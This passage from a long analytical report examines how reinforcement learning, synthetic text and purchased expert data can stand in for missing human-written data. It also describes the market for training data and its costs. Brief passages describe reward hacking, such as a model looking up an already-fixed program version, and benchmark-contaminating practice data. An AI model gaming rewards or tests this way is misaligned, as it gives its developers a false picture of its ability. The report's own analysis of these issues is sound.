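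To train a model on this problem, a developer needs the answer, 73, but not a worked solution. If the model makes 16 attempts and four end in 73, with correct attempts scored 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The GRPO formula then gives each correct attempt a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. A phrase that is equally common in correct and wrong attempts gains nothing overall, because 4 × 1.73 cancels 12 × 0.58. A step that appears mostly in correct attempts becomes more likely, even though no one has labeled it as good.

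Checking only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution to this problem by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before any RL. The model first arrives at a negative number of residents, writes that this is impossible and starts again. It then finds the right formula, but gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when adding the four ownership figures, and 805 instead of 905 when adding 437 and 468. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer of 73. Yue and colleagues present the solution as correct, and a verifier that compared only the final number would also accept it.

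Besides a verifier, the method needs a supply of tasks, and these mostly come from people's earlier work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public project that made practice tasks for coding models out of 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the total. Another project has a model insert bugs into existing programs and keeps a bug only if it breaks a test. That produces many more tasks but still starts with a working program and its tests.

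The last requirement is a base model that sometimes succeeds. Since a group of 16 failures teaches the model nothing, what matters is how often a group contains a success:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 16 attempts include a success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 4 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 1,000,000 |

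A rare success does count for more. A single correct attempt among 16 gets a weight of 3.87, more than twice what each correct attempt would get if there were four. But at a success rate of one in a million, the developer would have to run about 62,500 groups to find one the model could learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, as a result, the problems that most require a new way of reasoning provide no signal.

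Developers can reduce this problem in two ways. They can give partial credit. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), for example, scores a program by the fraction of tests it passes, so one failed attempt can score higher than another. They can also start with easier problems and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Both methods require a person or program to produce the intermediate tests and problems.

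### Training without human solutions

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the best-known attempt to teach a model to reason without showing it human reasoning. The Chinese company trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly with reinforcement learning, skipping the usual stage of supervised examples. Automatic checks rewarded the model only for matching known final answers in mathematics, writing code that passed test cases, and putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with one attempt per problem, up from 15.6% at the start of training and well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

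The run made 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. This was only 1.6 passes over the questions, so a typical question got about 26 attempts. If the model's success rate on a question had stayed at 0.1%, it would have had a 2.5% chance of answering that question correctly during the run. Success rates did change, presumably because practice on easier questions brought harder ones within reach, but the model needed some correct answers to start learning. Its initial success rate was 15.6%, which it owed to pre-training on human text. RL replaced the worked solutions, but people still supplied the pre-training text and the questions with known answers.

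The company then had to add more data to make the model pleasant to use. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so the finished DeepSeek-R1 first learned from thousands of examples in a conversational style. No rule can check whether an ordinary answer is helpful, so the company trained a second model to score answers, using 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. It used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. Over millions of attempts, a test suite remains much more reliable than a model's helpfulness scores, which limits how much a developer can replace human examples with practice.

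*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the human questions. In this system, one model both sets tasks and attempts to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output. For example, a program might double the numbers in a list and reverse their order, turning [1, 2, 3] into [6, 4, 2]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. The system uses a Python interpreter to check all three kinds of answer.

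The proposer also earns a reward. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, the proposer gets

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver completes in two of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it completes in seven. It receives no reward for impossible or trivial tasks, so it learns to propose tasks that the solver can only just do.

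Zhao and colleagues report that their system beat earlier models by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and coding, even though those models had trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples. Practice on Python also raised mathematics scores by 10.9 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code. But the "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, because both models had already learned from a great deal of human text. The choice of text affected the results, since the code version started 3.6 points behind in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. The interpreter can only check answers about Python programs, however many tasks the proposer sets.

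### Whether practice adds ability or draws it out

If RL can only make a model use what pre-training gave it, then missing text sets a ceiling that no amount of practice will raise. Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they took n attempts, counted the c correct ones and computed

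pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one attempt in 256 is correct, pass@16 is 6.25% and pass@256 is 100%.

The measure distinguishes how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve at all. For example, a base model might solve every problem in a set 2% of the time, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the set and the base model solves 2% on average. With 256 attempts, the trained model still solves 60%, but the base model solves 99.4%.

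Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Here are their results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after 450 RL updates:

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held out | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The model became much more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once and the RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Results were similar on a sample of coding problems, except that the trained version solved one problem the base model did not.

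With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one valid argument for five of the six clear cases. This is reassuring, but six cases are very few, and the example of the town of 900 people shows how easily a reader can miss a lucky error. Coding problems are better evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

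These results are also partly hopeful, because even if RL adds no new ability, existing base models have a lot of ability that it has not yet made reliable. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from later training alone. If they are right, a developer can make a lot of progress without better pre-training text, although OpenAI was buying large amounts of other human data during those months.

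*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that later training cannot bring out a capability that pre-training never supplied. Its argument starts from a model that matched an early OpenAI reasoning model after training on just 1,000 examples, presumably because it already had the ability. That explanation is reasonable for one case, but it doesn't show that later training can never do more than bring out existing abilities, and controlled experiments have since produced examples where it did.

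### Combining known steps

ProRL, a 2025 study of unusually long RL runs, argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its base model cannot solve even with many attempts. *Scaling Up RL*, a separate NVIDIA report on long runs, found that about 16,000 GPU-hours of training, with several restarts, improved a small model's single-attempt results by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But both sides of the dispute expect single-attempt gains, and the model had already learned from solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

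It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning gives ordinary models strategies that were absent from their pre-training text, because nobody outside the developer knows what that text contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". In pre-training, the model saw only single steps like these. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, and its reward depended only on the final letter and the correct format.

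The harder strings needed more single steps than would fit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easier levels. It had learned shortcuts that no training example contained, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one move.

Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts did not work as well. The model improved faster at first, then stopped improving and produced many invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened to do no harm, like the two cancelling errors in the AIME solution. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so it makes a mistake less likely if that mistake is more common in failures than in successes.

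This is good evidence that RL can build procedures that were practically out of the base model's reach. However, the problems were hard because of the 256-token limit, and the base model had already learned every rule. With a larger limit, it might have solved some of them by a slower method. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with a ready-made model, Qwen3-4B. After RL, it could simplify, within 16 attempts, logic circuits that it had rarely been able to simplify in 1,024. The new methods were again combinations of steps the model could already perform.

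### Missing components

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested what happens when one of the steps is missing. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 10 wrapping round to 0. Applying F to 40712 gives 07124, and applying G to that gives 37124. Qu taught three small models different combinations of these operations, then gave them all the same RL training on sequences of two to four operations. The table shows how often each model then solved new problems in a single attempt.

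| Teaching before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, plus 100 worked sequences using both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, plus 300 worked sequences using both | 17% | 23% | 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 worked sequences | 45% | 98% | 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 worked sequences | 99% | 99% | 87% |

A model that knew only F made no progress, which is unsurprising because nothing about F reveals what G does. A random five-digit string would match G's correct output once in 100,000 tries. Two of the three models also failed when they knew both operations separately. The exception, Gemma, had solved six of 2,000 practice problems at least once before RL, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

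About 300 examples took models from complete failure to a point where RL could produce most of the remaining improvement. These were toy problems, and a real profession involves far more than two operations, but the result is encouraging because it suggests that RL can greatly reduce the amount of text a skill requires, though not eliminate it.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue found a similar threshold for whole subjects. They trained models with 100 million parameters on generated arithmetic problems, then tested whether RL could get them to apply the same reasoning to stories with a new setting, such as teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. RL failed when none or 0.1% of the pre-training data covered the new setting. When 1% did, as simple two-step examples, RL worked even on problems with 20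 steps.

The experiment used one model size and one amount of data, so it can't show whether the 1% threshold is a percentage of the training text or a fixed number of tokens. The models trained on 10 billion tokens, so 1% was roughly 100 million. If the threshold is a percentage, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 100 billion, far more than most specialised subjects could supply. Large models learn many rare subjects from much less than 1% of their text, which suggests that the percentage does not apply to them.

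Zhang and colleagues also offer the best explanation of why earlier studies disagreed. RL did not increase pass@128 on problems with up to 10 steps, which pre-training had covered thoroughly. It raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points, provided the practice problems were slightly too hard for the base model. Practice on much harder problems was less useful because the model almost never solved them. RL would therefore make existing ability more reliable in studies that used familiar mathematics, and produce new ability in studies that used new combinations of skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that RL produced new combinations in models that had the component skills, but only made existing behaviour more frequent in a model that lacked them.

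Studies still disagree about whether RL widens or narrows what a model can do. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RL to unfinished base models and found that it widened their range, narrowing it only when supervised training came first. Yet Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics with models that had gone straight from pre-training to RL. Perhaps the Qwen base models had already seen many worked solutions, which would have acted like supervised training, but outsiders can't check. Pass@k may also be too blunt to settle the matter, as *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) argues, because it counts solved problems without showing how a model solved them. Bansal and colleagues also found that, on harder problems, choosing the right pre-training data helped RL more than using a larger model did, which bears more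 directly on missing knowledge.

Cai and colleagues deliberately tried to get models past the threshold. They sampled a model 256 times on each problem, chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, and trained it on a teacher's solutions before continuing with RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary RL had lowered it by half a point. The gain seems to have come from about 60 well-chosen solutions, though the method also selected better practice problems. The method requires a teacher who can write those solutions, so it can't be used for a technique that nobody has mastered.

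### Text that models write

Training a model on solutions written by a stronger "teacher" model is one use of synthetic data, and it clearly can expand the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The training gave the smaller model knowledge that it lacked but DeepSeek-R1 already had. An AI developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

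When a model writes text for its successor with no outside help, a basic result in information theory applies. Let W be some fact about the world, T the text a model learned from, and S the text it then writes using only T. The information that S carries about W, written I(W; S), obeys

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T).

Rewriting a text can make a fact easier to learn by stating it in 50 different ways, which matters for models that need many examples to learn something. It can also draw out conclusions that nobody had stated, but it can't supply a fact, such as someone's birthday, that the original text doesn't contain or imply.

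Copying can even lose information. Suppose one document in a set of 1,000 mentions a rare fact. Even if a model learns every frequency in the set exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does and the next model trains only on the new documents, the fact is permanently lost. After ten such generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%, while a fact that started in 100 of the documents would almost certainly survive.

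Shumailov and colleagues made this effect famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first and quality then declined. The obvious reply is that nobody has to throw the old data away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where each generation added its output to the human data instead of replacing it. In their simplest mathematical case, the error after n generations is proportional to n if the data are replaced each time. If the data accumulate, it is proportional to

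1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds about 1.64. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, so its errors do less harm.

AI progress is unlikely to end with models collapsing into nonsense, because developers have kept their old collections of human text and can filter what they add. But keeping the old text preserves only the knowledge already in it. An archive of everything people wrote before 2023 has nothing about version 1.0 of the programming language Mojo, and mixing in machine-written text, however carefully, doesn't fill that gap.

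The best proportions are less clear. Forethought notes that, with current methods, training only on synthetic data often gives worse results than mixing in some human data. It also expects that an AI system that invents a new technique would have to write many varied examples before its successors could use the technique well. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that RL would then help most in combination with text. With the same compute, further training on suitable text followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on their hardest problems, even though a program had generated all the text. The text was reliable because the program contained the correct rules of arithmetic.

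### Where the missing information is

A verifier can provide information that is missing from a model's own writing, because its verdict depends on something outside the model. However, each attempt provides little information. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely, and an average of about 0.01 bits when the success rate is 0.1%. A forum answer that names the correct function may save thousands of attempts.

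RL is a poor substitute for human data when the goal is to learn facts, even where it is possible. A verifier programmed with an official's birthday could reject wrong dates, and a model that never repeated a guess would find the right one after 183 tries on average. But whoever built the verifier would already need to know the date, and could write it down instead.

RL is far better suited to skills with automatic feedback, such as programming. GPT-4o solved about 1% of the hardest Gleam tasks. If it had a 1% chance of solving each task, 15% of groups of 16 attempts would include a success, which is enough for RL to begin. More likely, the model could solve a few tasks fairly often and most of them never. In that case, a manual or a few hundred examples might provide the start that Qu's models needed, and RL could then improve the model further. The Gleam and Cangjie researchers did not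 try this combination, but it looks like the most promising approach for programming languages that little has been written about.

In mathematics, models can in principle go even further beyond what people have written. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so a model can practise on statements that no one has proved and get a reliable verdict. But the checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended, and a proof in ordinary prose isn't verified until an expert reads it or someone translates it into formal language for the checker.

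Judgement is the hardest case. Kourabi and Patel describe how AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's work. A rubric may be much shorter than the examples it replaces, because the expert only has to recognise good work, not produce thousands of examples of it. But a rubric leaves out tacit knowledge, since it includes only what the expert can put into words, and a model trained against an incomplete rubric may learn only to meet the listed criteria. Some companies now have models write the rubrics, which works only if those models can already distinguish good work from bad.

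Laboratory experiments can also verify a model's proposals. In this case the missing information exists, but obtaining it takes time. If 1% of proposals succeed and they are tested one at a time, a success comes about every two minutes when each test takes a second, and about every two years when each test takes a week. A hundred laboratories running week-long tests in parallel would find about one success a week.

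## What the market for paid training data shows

A developer who lacks a rubric, or a few hundred worked examples of a skill, can pay people to write them. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake recruit and manage these people and sell what they produce. They have customers largely because people have recorded some kinds of work much better than others. Software engineers put huge amounts of code and discussion online, but Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese article about Handshake, points out that most occupations have no equivalent of GitHub. It gives the example of a petroleum engineer, who decides what to do next from well data, old files and specialist software. Petroleum engineering textbooks don't show an engineer making that series of decisions.

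### What AI developers buy

The market's older products are written answers and ratings of a model's answers. Developers also buy demonstrations of every step in a job, such as the financial models that OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers to build. Another product is the rubric, a list of criteria for grading a model's attempts. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, describes a rubric from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, a model earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole benchmark contains nearly 50,000 criteria.

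Rubric writers often spend 10 hours or more on one rubric. People in the industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours to write, or about 500 people working full-time for a year.

Reinforcement learning (RL) environments are a growing part of the business. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. For Epoch AI's study of these environments, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and suppliers about prices and other topics. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) gives some prices for recorded work in China.

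| Product | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One RL task, such as repairing a program until its tests pass | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Record of a real user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, roughly $150 to $450 |
| Record of a complex job across several tools (China) | About 10,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 |

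A reinforcement learning (RL) environment that replicates an office application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one. Contracts commonly run to six or seven figures a quarter. Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use, which suggests that part of the data's value is that competitors don't have it. An exclusive environment is used to train only the buyer's models, whereas anyone could read an answer on Stack Overflow.

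Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2–3% of its attempts at a new task. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may discard the task and need a harder one. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, expects every new generation of models to require more complex tasks. Developers therefore have to keep buying tasks, even for a skill they have already paid to teach.

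### Spending on data and on compute

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of AI models, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. This half-year revenue was 70% more than in all of 2025. In November its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Handshake's annualised gross revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Handshake pays about 60–70% of that to its experts, but gross revenue is the right measure of customer spending.

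Nobody has good statistics for the whole industry. Investors and insiders gave The Verge a rough estimate of over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. Adding up suppliers' revenues would not be much more reliable, because suppliers buy from one another. Mercor, for example, entered the business when Scale AI asked it for 1,200 software engineers, and a simple total would count Scale's payment for them twice.

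These sums are still small beside spending on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at least an estimated $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Mercor's revenue from all its model-making customers over the same six months was about 9% of that. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. If the industry estimate is right, all AI developers together spent about as much on data in 2025 as OpenAI spent on research compute.

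Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the compute for training that year's leading models. But they counted only final training runs, and developers spend far more on compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending for OpenAI, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If shares like these held across the industry, data labelling would have cost 30 to 70 cents for every dollar of research compute.

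The data and compute budgets also overlap, because developers use compute to produce data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that data generation takes around 20% of compute. Payments to suppliers therefore understate how much developers spend on data.

### The price of another Stack Overflow

Suppose a developer wanted to commission an archive as large as Stack Overflow's, which has roughly 36 million answers. A low price might be $10 per answer, which pays for 20 minutes of work at $30 an hour, about the rate Surge AI has paid its contractors. This leaves out checking and the supplier's fee. A high price might be $100 per answer, the amount Zhu and Kang assume for one human-labelled training example.

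| Purchase | At $10 per answer | At $100 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole archive, 36 million answers | $360 million | $3.6 billion |
| Revising a tenth of it every year | $36 million a year | $360 million a year |
| 10,000 answers about one new programming tool | $100,000 | $1 million |

The largest AI companies could afford even the high price, which is about 60% of what Anthropic spent in six months on compute for training, research and internal use. The work would be harder to organise than to finance, since 36 million answers at 20 minutes each would take 6,000 people a year. A licence to an existing archive costs far less. Reddit's licensing contracts are worth about $60 million a year according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), although the quarterly income that PPC Land reported implies more than twice that. Reddit's users wrote the posts without pay, and the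 company can license the same posts to several developers.

However, the commissioned archive would lack much of what made Stack Overflow useful. Stack Overflow's questions came from people who had run into problems in their own work. A contractor can invent a plausible question about Mojo, but is unlikely to think of a fault that appears only with one graphics card and last month's driver. The contractor also can't tell how many programmers will run into that fault, while repeated questions and votes on a forum give some indication.

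Readers on public forums also tested the answers. The person who asked could try a suggested fix on the machine that had the problem, and later readers could vote on it or add a correction when a new version broke it. A developer could pay a second expert to check each commissioned answer, but that expert would probably test it on one computer, on one day. The revision costs in the table also leave out the work of finding which tenth of the answers has gone out of date. Forum users found outdated answers when they followed old advice and it failed.

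Companies with a working product can recover some of this. Foody told The Verge that Mercor's support staff handle the customer requests its AI agent can't manage, then update the agent's rubrics so it can handle similar requests next time. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has pointed out that its users produce the sort of data AI developers pay for. A popular assistant may be a better source of questions from real use than any number of contractors, but a new tool with few users will still generate few questions.

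### What suppliers find hard to provide

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Building them requires expert red-teamers, who look for ways to make a system fail, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He sees the same scarcity in many other fields and warns that a company that tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

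Higher pay may attract experts from other work, but it can't quickly create more of them. If, hypothetically, only 200 people in the world could design a certain kind of task, and each task took one person a week, they could produce at most about 10,000 tasks a year. A developer that paid double might get more of their time, but that would leave less for other developers.

Barber and Denain heard a somewhat different complaint from one founder, who said that finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality was. The two accounts may describe different fields, since many more people can check a spreadsheet than can invent a new attack on a language model. Interviewees also worried about contractors who secretly use language models to write their tasks. A developer that pays for human knowledge but gets a model's output may gain nothing it couldn't have generated itself.

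Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL training, so a flawed task bought for $200 could waste 12 times its price in compute. Some environments that replicate websites are too buggy to be useful. Others allow reward hacking, for instance when a model asked to fix a bug can look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Suppliers may need many rounds of revision to prevent such shortcuts.

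Huxiu describes worse problems in China, where layers of subcontractors can take so much of a 5-million-yuan order that the people at the bottom receive 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of such an order may be careful work and the other 95% padding, which is still included in figures for total spending.

Suppliers benefit from describing human expertise as scarce, because scarcity supports their prices. They have much less reason to admit that they cannot produce good work faster, because that limits how much they can sell. Their complaints about quality are therefore fairly credible. Foody's claim that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius" calls for more caution, because Mercor can sell much more data if each skill requires its own. Chetan Rane of Scale AI made a similar but milder claim to Kantrowitz, saying that some generalisation happens but has fundamental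 limitations.

### Recordings of people at work

AI developers could record people doing their normal jobs instead of asking experts to write everything down. Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI systems would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months.

The cost also looks manageable for the largest companies. If a developer paid each person's full wage at $100,000 a year, covering one occupation would cost about $33 million. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, which would bring the total to about $27 billion. The actual cost might be much lower, because these people would still be doing their usual work and might accept a small bonus for being on camera. But each occupation includes many kinds of work,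 and Davidson accepts that an AI system would take longer to learn skills specific to one role, because it would have to shadow the one person who does it.

Davidson's estimate covers the time needed to collect the recordings. He assumes that AI developers will by then have a method that learns from as little data as a person does, so he expects the recordings to be enough. McIntyre says recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods to use directly. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, doubts that even a much more ambitious programme would work quickly. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering an AI system's questions. Even then, he suspects that developers would need months of data to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would need more time to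 learn how to use such data.

With today's learning methods, McIntyre and Reed have the stronger case. A screen recording of a researcher turning down a project may show only a document closing, not the reasons a model needs. Narration would help only where people can put those reasons into words.

Three hundred years of recordings made in four months also can't show the whole of any job that takes longer than four months. An accountant's recordings might cover one quarterly report but not a full tax year. Recording more people adds variety, but learning how longer projects turn out requires waiting or finding old records.

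Some companies already record simpler work. Micro1, another data supplier, has hired hundreds of people to film themselves handling objects at home, according to the business site Inc. Russia, and uses the films to build a dataset for training robots. Filming suits this work better than it suits research judgement, because much of what a robot needs to learn is visible in the movement.

### Data that firms keep or sell

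Firms already hold many of the long records that new recordings would lack, such as old contracts, abandoned designs and customer complaints. According to Davidson, they refuse to share these records because a firm's advantage often comes from them. If an AI company trained a general model on them, the firm's competitors could use that model.

Davidson nevertheless expects many firms to sell eventually. An AI company that combined a firm's data with its models might create far more value than the firm could earn alone, so it could afford to pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in shares. Some executives would refuse because they want to run their own business or hope for a better price later. In a more modest deal, the AI company would train a model that only that firm could use. Davidson finds this kind of deal more convincing because the firm would keep its advantage,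 and competitors that refused similar deals might fall behind.

Both kinds of deal require trust, and a breach at a supplier gives firms a reason to hesitate. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses a 2026 hack of Mercor, whose datasets it describes as important to America's lead in AI. Employees may also object to training their replacements, and the law may restrict the use of customers' data.

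*How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a 2025 TechCrunch article, describes how AI developers partly get around these refusals by hiring people who used to work at the firms. A former banker can show how to build a financial model and explain common mistakes, but can't legitimately supply the bank's files or remember the details of hundreds of old deals.

Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. Former employees can supply a lot of the general knowledge. Mercor now also sells companies data and tests for training their own models, which is close to Davidson's modest deal. Those models could automate a great deal of work inside the companies without adding anything to the public record or to the general models everyone else uses.

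### Measuring what a purchase adds

A buyer can test a dataset by training one model with it and another without it, which researchers call an ablation test. If M is all the other training material and P is the purchase, then

gain per dollar = [score(M + P) − score(M)] / price of P.

Huxiu reports that large Chinese buyers now run such tests on each supplier's data and permanently drop suppliers that do poorly. The results are much better evidence of the data's value than the size of an order. But Barber and Denain describe the market as largely closed to outsiders, who therefore see prices far more often than test results.

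The result also depends on what data the developer already has. Suppose either of two similar datasets raises a model's score from 60 to 70, and both together raise it to 71. Whichever dataset the developer tests second will appear to add only one point. The result depends on the choice of test as well. Huxiu reports that some Chinese suppliers create benchmarks and then sell practice data from the same source, which can raise a model's score without making it much better at the work the benchmark is meant to measure.

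Zhu and Kang compare the cost of data with the result in two public cases. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns ordinary questions into database queries, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini on that task after training on 600 examples with $360 of compute. MiniMax-M1, a general reasoning model, used 140,000 examples and about $500,000 of compute for its reinforcement learning, and matched or beat Claude Opus 4 on benchmarks. At $100 per example, the data would have cost $60,000 for SkyRL-SQL and $14 million for MiniMax-M1.

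But the $100 is Zhu and Kang's assumption, and they don't know what MiniMax spent on labelling. SkyRL-SQL also used a new training algorithm, so its results can't be credited to the data alone. Still, the case suggests that a few hundred good examples can be enough to teach a narrow skill when the base model has already learned a lot about databases, much as Qu found with 300 worked sequences.

Spending on training data is good evidence that buyers expect it to help, but poor evidence that they have replaced what public forums used to provide. Much of the recent growth in spending is on data about office workflows, which never had a public archive, so spending would probably have risen even if Stack Overflow were still busy. Buyers could also be wrong about the data's value, or paying mainly to keep up with competitors.

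Suppliers told The Verge that demand is highest where work is both valuable and easy to check, with software first, followed by finance and consulting. Smaller gaps in what AI models can do may still attract a buyer when one business needs them filled. Eight Sleep, which makes smart mattresses, found that existing models struggled to detect snoring, so it hired the data company Centaur AI, which enlisted more than 50,000 people to label recordings of snores. A programming language with a few thousand users may have no such buyer, even though 10,000 answers about it might cost only $100,000.

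## Historical cases of protein structures, board games and driving

Biologists spent half a century building the Protein Data Bank (PDB), long before any AI company would have paid for it. The archive holds the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the chain-like molecules that do much of the work in living cells. It later became essential to AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind that learned from it to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the links in the chain. Programs that play the board game Go turned out not to need human records, while developers of self-driving cars had to collect most of their records on the road. Comparing these cases gives some idea of how long a missing archive can delay AI.

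### How biologists came to share protein structures

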